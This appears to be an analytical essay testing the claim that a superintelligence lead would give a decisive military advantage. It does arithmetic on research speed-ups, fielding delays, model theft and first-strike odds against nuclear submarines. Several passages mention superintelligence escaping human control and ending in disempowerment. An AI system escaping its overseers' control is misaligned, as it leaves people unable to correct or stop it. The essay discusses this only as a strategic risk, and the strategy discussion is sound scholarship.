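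*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the view that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage the "dominance doctrine", and finds a common sequence in its supporters' writings. AI takes over research on AI, so a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. The leader then uses its AI to develop and mass-produce new weapons, disarms its opponents cheaply and stops their AI programmes. All this requires the leader to keep control of its AI. People who expect superintelligence to escape control agree with much of the sequence, but expect it to end in human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

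### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of this claim in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones. He argues that if they worked on weapons, they could make a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade. He compares this to a twentieth century in which armies went from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, and to nuclear missiles a couple of years later.

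He uses the Gulf War to illustrate the military advantage such progress would bring. He puts the coalition's technological lead over Iraq at 20 to 30 years, a difference he notes was not godlike. By his count, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. If superintelligence compresses decades of progress into a few years, he argues, a country that has it one to three years before its rival could be as far ahead as the coalition was.

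He thinks a lead of only months might also be decisive if AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. The first superintelligences might then win without new hardware, for example by hacking into the rival's forces and shutting them down. This argument doesn't depend on the comparison with 1991, so it needs its own evidence.

### How many years a lead is worth

Aschenbrenner leaves the conversion from one kind of lead to the other implicit, but it is simple. If military research runs k times as fast as before, a lead of L calendar years is worth

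k × L

years of military technology at the old pace. The speed-up that a country needs to match the Gulf War lead therefore depends on how long its own lead is:

| Lead in superintelligence | Speed-up needed for 20 years of technology | Speed-up needed for 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7 | 10 |
| 2 years | 10 | 15 |
| 1 year | 20 | 30 |
| 6 months | 40 | 60 |
| 3 months | 80 | 120 |

A century of progress in ten years is a tenfold speed-up, so a two-year lead would equal 20 years of progress at the normal pace. A one-year lead would equal only ten. For the lower end of Aschenbrenner's "year or two or three" to equal 20, a century of progress would have to take closer to five years. The American lead over China in AI models is now roughly six months. For that lead to produce an advantage like the one in the Gulf War, military technology would have to advance by a century in about two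 years.

The formula also slightly overstates the gap. If the two forces start level and one speeds up earlier, the gap is (k − 1) × L, or 18 years instead of 20 for a two-year lead, and it takes the full two years to reach that size.

Nobody has measured k. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, quotes the head of Microsoft on the goal of compressing 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, again a factor of ten. It also cites a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI could slow science down by helping researchers make good predictions from wrong theories. Pruet and colleagues think the case for a substantial speed-up gets stronger with each new result, but they find very few measurements and no sound way to project them forward.

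The benchmark of 20 to 30 years could also be too high or too low. Iraq's best tank, the T-72, entered Soviet service in the 1970s and the American M1A1 followed in the 1980s, so the lead in tanks was closer to ten years. If ten years was enough, a two-year lead needs a speed-up of only 5. But the Iraqis also made mistakes, and when Biddle simulated the battle without those mistakes, the Americans lost almost 50 vehicles instead of two. Against a skilled army, even a 30-year lead might not be enough for such a one-sided victory.

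### Time to test, build and train

A design helps in war only after engineers have tested it, factories have built it in numbers and soldiers have learned to use it. Call the time this takes D. When the rival gets its own superintelligence, L years after the leader, the leader's forces contain only what its researchers had designed D years earlier. That is worth k × (L − D) years of technology. With k at 10, the advantage in years is:

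| Lead in superintelligence | No delay | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 years | 20 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 year | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Faster research can't make up for a delay in fielding weapons that equals the lead. With research 60 times faster (k = 60), a six-month lead is worth 30 years of ordinary research if new weapons reach the troops immediately, 15 years if they take three months, and nothing if they take six.

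The delay postpones the advantage but doesn't eliminate it, as long as the rival needs just as long to field its own new weapons. With a two-year lead and a one-year delay, the leader's forces are about 10 years ahead at the end of the second year and nearly 20 at the end of the third. But during that third year the rival also has a superintelligence, which it can use for jobs that need no factories, such as defending its networks or hiding its missile launchers.

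Delays do more harm when designers have to learn from tests of one generation of weapons before they can design the next, because testing then slows invention. Suppose that 80% of the time needed for progress goes to thinking, which AI makes ten times as fast, and 20% goes to testing and building, which continue at the old pace. Overall progress is then 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10), or about 3.6 times as fast, so a two-year lead is equivalent to about seven years at the old pace. Infinitely fast thinking would raise this only to ten years. A two-year lead can be equivalent to 20 years only if the work that AI cannot speed up originally took at most a tenth of the time.

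That share varies widely between weapons, because testing a stealth fighter takes far longer than modifying a drone. Organisations also cause delays, as navies did with radio. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

Aschenbrenner concedes that there may be "many frictions", but he expects robots to build factories that build more robots, which would shorten production as well as research. He also suggests that simulations could replace some of the tests. His argument is most convincing for software, where a new tool can be in use the day it is finished, and least convincing for submarines.

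He also wants to use part of the lead for safety, for instance by pausing for six months in the middle of the acceleration to check that the AI is under control. The pause shortens L by the same amount. If k is 10, a six-month pause reduces the leader's advantage by five years of military technology, and a country that is only six months ahead would lose its whole lead.

### Hoarded inventions

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a decisive lead doesn't require a sudden leap. He starts from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He gives at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world.

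His benchmark is also 30 years, but he bases it on three centuries of history instead of one war. He writes that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that fighter aircraft facing aircraft 30 years older would be limited only by their ammunition. He borrows the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. He claims that on several occasions the strongest state was more than 400 points ahead of the entire world of 30 years earlier.

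The strongest state could rarely have beaten the rest of the world in its own time, so the claim implies that 30 years of progress multiplies the odds of victory at least tenfold. If the increase is exactly tenfold and accumulates evenly, a 20-year lead over an otherwise equal rival gives an 82% chance of winning, and a ten-year lead gives 68%. On this scale an advantage becomes decisive gradually, so a year lost to testing and production matters a good deal. Kokotajlo admits that he is not a historian, and his comparison uses hypothetical wars.

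A 20-year lead need not involve exotic technology. It might mean that one army has rifles that aim and fire by themselves, tens of thousands of drones, and a command network that finds enemy units before they move, while its opponent has none of these. Russia and Ukraine have both fielded large numbers of drones since 2022, but they did so at nearly the same time, so the war doesn't show what one side could do if only it had them.

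Kokotajlo models how one project could get so far ahead. Every project in the model can use all published inventions as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the most secret inventions leads, even if the rest of the world invents far more. Suppose the world publishes 100 inventions a year, and two projects make 11 and 10 a year that they keep secret. After five years the leading project can use 555 inventions, the second 550 and everyone else 500. The leader made fewer than a tenth of all the inventions, and its lead over the others is still growing.

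Measured in time, though, that lead is only about two and a half weeks, because the second project gains 110 inventions a year. A project with no secrets is six and a half months behind. The lead can reach years only if secret inventions also speed up further invention. Kokotajlo left this effect out of the simple model, but he expects it to widen the gap very quickly.

Spies and leaks would shrink a hoarder's lead. He doubts that they would speed up 10 to 100 times along with research, since they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the American atomic bomb project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. In his scenario, a one-year lead shrinks to six months. If research moves 10 to 100 times as fast as before, six months of it equal 5 to 50 years at the old pace. (He gives 15 to 150 years, which would require research to move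 30 to 300 times as fast.) A 5-year lead would fall well short of his own 30-year standard.

Secrecy also costs money, because a project that hides its inventions cannot sell them freely. In an economy growing at record speed, competitors that sell theirs could soon outspend it. Kokotajlo replies that AI companies already operate at a loss for years at a time. A government could also fund a secret project by taxing the growing economy, which seems more durable than running at a loss.

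### Beating an army and ruling a country

Vietnam and Afghanistan are the usual counterexamples to the idea that a long technological lead brings control. Mateusz, who writes for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds Iraq. He notes that in all three wars the United States was far stronger than its opponent but failed to get the government it wanted. His most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have driven off attempts at contact. He grants that outsiders have little to gain there.

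These cases are better evidence about governing a population than about destroying an army. In Vietnam, the Soviet Union and China also supplied the weaker side with modern weapons, so the technological gap was smaller than a comparison of the two opponents suggests. Iraq shows the difference between military victory and political control most clearly. American forces routed its army in 1991 and again, within weeks, in 2003, but the occupation that followed did not produce the political order Washington had planned. A superintelligence that gave its owner a victory like that of 1991 would meet Aschenbrenner's standard for a decisive advantage but could still fall short of Bostrom's.

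Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide the means to rule as well. He fears that a dictator could use millions of robotic police, mass surveillance and reliable lie detection to hold power permanently. The same tools might have defeated an insurgency. But Mateusz asks whether a country could impose its values without unacceptable moral harm, so his point still holds for governments unwilling to use such tools.

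Mateusz also describes a middle case, in which the United States could win a war against China and its partners but would suffer heavily. This advantage would help in negotiations but would not let the leading country dictate terms. He finds that most supporters of a race say little about how a government would use such an advantage.

### A leap, and an answer to nuclear weapons

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive, and name two conditions for this. Military capability must leap ahead instead of improving gradually, because otherwise other states could start their own projects and stay roughly level. Superintelligence must also defeat nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear power can no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

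Whether an improvement counts as a leap depends on the length of the lead. A speed-up of 10 looks gradual to a rival that is one month behind, because it puts the rival only ten months behind in technology. The same speed-up puts a rival that is three years behind 30 years behind in technology. The condition therefore depends on k × L, the speed-up multiplied by the length of the lead, and a country that kept its lead long enough would not need a discontinuity. Katzke and Futerman think a country is unlikely to keep its lead that long, since rivals who saw the threat coming would interfere.

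Pruet and colleagues describe one way a small difference between two AI systems could have an abrupt effect. Some military moves look attractive for the first few steps and turn out badly later. If a trap closes on the sixth step, a planner that looks five steps ahead walks into it, while one that looks seven steps ahead can set it. This would give the leader better tactics as well as better machines, which matters because skill contributed so much to the outcome in 1991. The example is theoretical, and they offer no evidence from real operations.

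Katzke and Futerman compare the leap required for a decisive advantage with the arrival of nuclear weapons. That is a high bar, and even the American monopoly on the atomic bomb did not bring world domination, partly because limited production left the United States with few bombs in the early years.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on hidden submarines and on trucks that move around so that an enemy does not know where to aim. Aschenbrenner thinks that better sensors and analysis could locate the submarines and trucks, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage the weapons, and mass-produced interceptors could stop any remaining missiles. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would let a country disarm a nuclear power without taking significant casualties.

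Pruet and colleagues use submarines to illustrate how fast research could overtake military planning. If AI sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, the field would by 2040 reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one first deploys, sensing would be 50 years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's service life. On these figures, sensing would reach that end-of-life level as early as 2035.

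The example holds even if neither side has a lead. If both sides sped up equally, a submarine would still keep its hull for decades while navies replaced the sensors used to hunt it, and each country could become able to find the other's boats. One side would gain an advantage only if it developed this ability well before the other.

The evidence so far is thin. Researchers have long worked on using AI to detect the faint magnetic disturbance of a submarine's hull and to combine different kinds of signal. Superconductors make extremely sensitive magnetic detectors, and superconductors that worked at higher temperatures would be easier to use at sea. AI has begun to show promise in the search for such materials, but Pruet and colleagues report no confirmed breakthroughs. Aschenbrenner gives no detection ranges or success rates.

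Mobile launchers are hard to hit because they can move while a missile is in flight. A truck moving at 40 km/h can travel 20 km during the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile, so it could be anywhere within about 1,250 square kilometres. If the attacker's weapon is five minutes away, the area shrinks to about 35 square kilometres. The attacker therefore needs either weapons that are already close, such as the small drones, or sensors that track the truck continuously and correct the missile's course in flight.

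### How good a first strike would have to be

Aschenbrenner cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel as evidence for missile defence. Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles and drones. That is an excellent result against conventional warheads, but if all 300 had been nuclear, about three would have landed.

An attacker could combine interception with a strike on the launchers. Take a rival with four submarines at sea and 50 warheads on each, and assume that every search and every interception succeeds or fails independently:

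| What the attacker can do | Chance that at least one warhead lands |
|---|---|
| Intercept 99% of warheads | 87% |
| Destroy each submarine with 90% probability | 34% |
| Both | 15% |
| Destroy each submarine with 99% probability and intercept 99% of warheads | 2% |

Two imperfect methods work much better together than either does alone, which supports Aschenbrenner's case. More interceptors per warhead would lower the numbers further. But in practice, a single cause often makes several attempts fail together. If there is one chance in ten that a new hull coating hides all four submarines at once, the last row rises from 2% to 10%, and no number of extra searches of the same kind would help.

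Whether 2% or 15% is good enough is a political question. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States might win an all-out war with China today but is unwilling to risk losing even one major city to do so. A government would also have to trust its estimate. It can practise following submarines in peacetime, but it cannot test its missile defence against a real nuclear attack.

The rival would respond, perhaps by adding decoys, putting more submarines to sea, or preparing to launch at the first sign of an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that merely believing an opponent can find their launchers would push nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert. AI could then make nuclear war more likely without giving anyone the ability to win one. Aschenbrenner also expects new weapons and defences to upset deterrence repeatedly, and he argues that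 this is a reason for a longer lead, so that one side can get through the dangerous period before the other catches up.

### Can the rival stay close enough?

Most supporters of a race imagine that some level of AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone below it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think progress may be more continuous. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If dominance requires a 15-level gap, a country with a two-year lead has to climb one level about every seven weeks, and one with a six-month lead has to climb a level every 12 days.

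Supporters would answer that self-improving AI could advance that fast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible, although returns to more computing power and data may diminish, and followers can train on the leader's outputs. But they argue that the faster AI improves, the greater the risk that nobody controls it, in which case no country would hold the advantage. Aschenbrenner shares this worry, so he wants a lead long enough to allow a pause. A two-year lead would be long enough for that, but a two-month lead would not.

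#### Theft of models

Security experts rate the security of AI companies at about 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 means a company can withstand the most determined efforts of a major state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that companies can reach level 4 or 5 within months. A rival that stole the newest model every three months would never have models more than three months behind the leader's. The leader would then need at least an 80-fold speed-up to turn that three-month lead into a 20-year lead in military technology.

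Aschenbrenner, the leading advocate of the race, agrees with his critics that theft could erase a lead. He wrote that stealing American algorithms and models was close to trivial, and that China could use a stolen model to start its own acceleration. He did not expect a shortage of practical know-how to protect the American lead, because he thought Chinese laboratories already knew how to run large training programmes and that the rest "could be conveyed in a one-hour call". He proposes locking down the American laboratories quickly, and his forecast of a decisive lead depends on this.

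If a rival stole the leader's model, the leader would still have more compute and could run more copies of it. The more progress relies on laboratory tests rather than on the number of AI researchers, the less of its research lead the leader would keep, because extra copies don't speed up the tests.

#### Factories and robots

New weapons must be built in large numbers to decide a war between major powers, and progress in robotics has been slower than in language models. On this point, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on Ding and Dafoe, who doubt that any country can turn AI quickly into military dominance. At Davidson's pace of one doubling a year, a two-year lead allows only a fourfold increase in production. That is far short of the thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile that Aschenbrenner describes.

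His supporters could reply that a country doesn't have to wait for its industry to grow, because it can convert the industry it has, as Britain did to build aircraft in the First World War. AI could also direct ordinary workers through unfamiliar tasks until there were enough robots. But conversion on this scale took Britain four years, and a rival would see it happening.

The stronger answer does not depend on factories. If a superintelligence could disable a rival's command networks, the leader's existing forces might be enough. That depends on whether the rival's defences are much worse than the leader's tools at the time of the attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research showing that even states with leading cyber forces have rarely done severe, targeted damage in wartime. That record comes from human hackers, so it is weak evidence about superintelligent ones, but it means nobody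 has yet seen the method work on the scale the argument requires.

#### Sabotage

A state that expects a rival to gain a lead in weapons has the same reason to strike first as one that expects a rival to gain a lead in income. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al.) proposes to turn the threat of sabotage into a stable arrangement, "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which no state builds superintelligence because the others would sabotage the project.

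Katzke and Futerman use the same incentive to argue against racing. If superintelligence would be decisive, a rival should see an American project as a threat to its survival. The United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if the rival did not understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if the rival thought it could win the race itself. If the rival did not understand the stakes, there would be much less reason to hurry. Secrecy is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres. If the rival thinks it could win, the race is close, so nobody has the lead that the case for racing depends on.

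Aschenbrenner also expects strong incentives to disable a rival's computing clusters before the rival pulls away. He wants the clusters on American soil, and once it is clear that the United States will win, he would offer China a deal that guarantees non-interference and shares the peaceful benefits. But this offer would come after the time when an attack would have been most useful. For the guarantee to prevent an attack, China would have to believe it before becoming powerless to enforce it.

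America's nuclear weapons might deter such an attack, but Katzke and Futerman think a rival could gamble that a limited cyber or conventional strike would not lead to nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also acknowledge that sabotage only delays development. Better algorithms and chips would keep spreading, and eventually developers might not need the large data centres that make good targets.

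Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call none of their objections conclusive, and they reduce the value of winning the race only modestly. In their scoring, a country that races alone gets 3 points instead of 4, the same as when both countries hold back. If both race, each gets 1, and a country that holds back while the other races gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but with these scores a country still never does worse by racing, whatever its rival does. Their doubts about decisive advantage are therefore not enough to justify holding back, and the paper also relies on the claim that restraint by one country, backed by agreements and deterrence, makes the other less likely to race.
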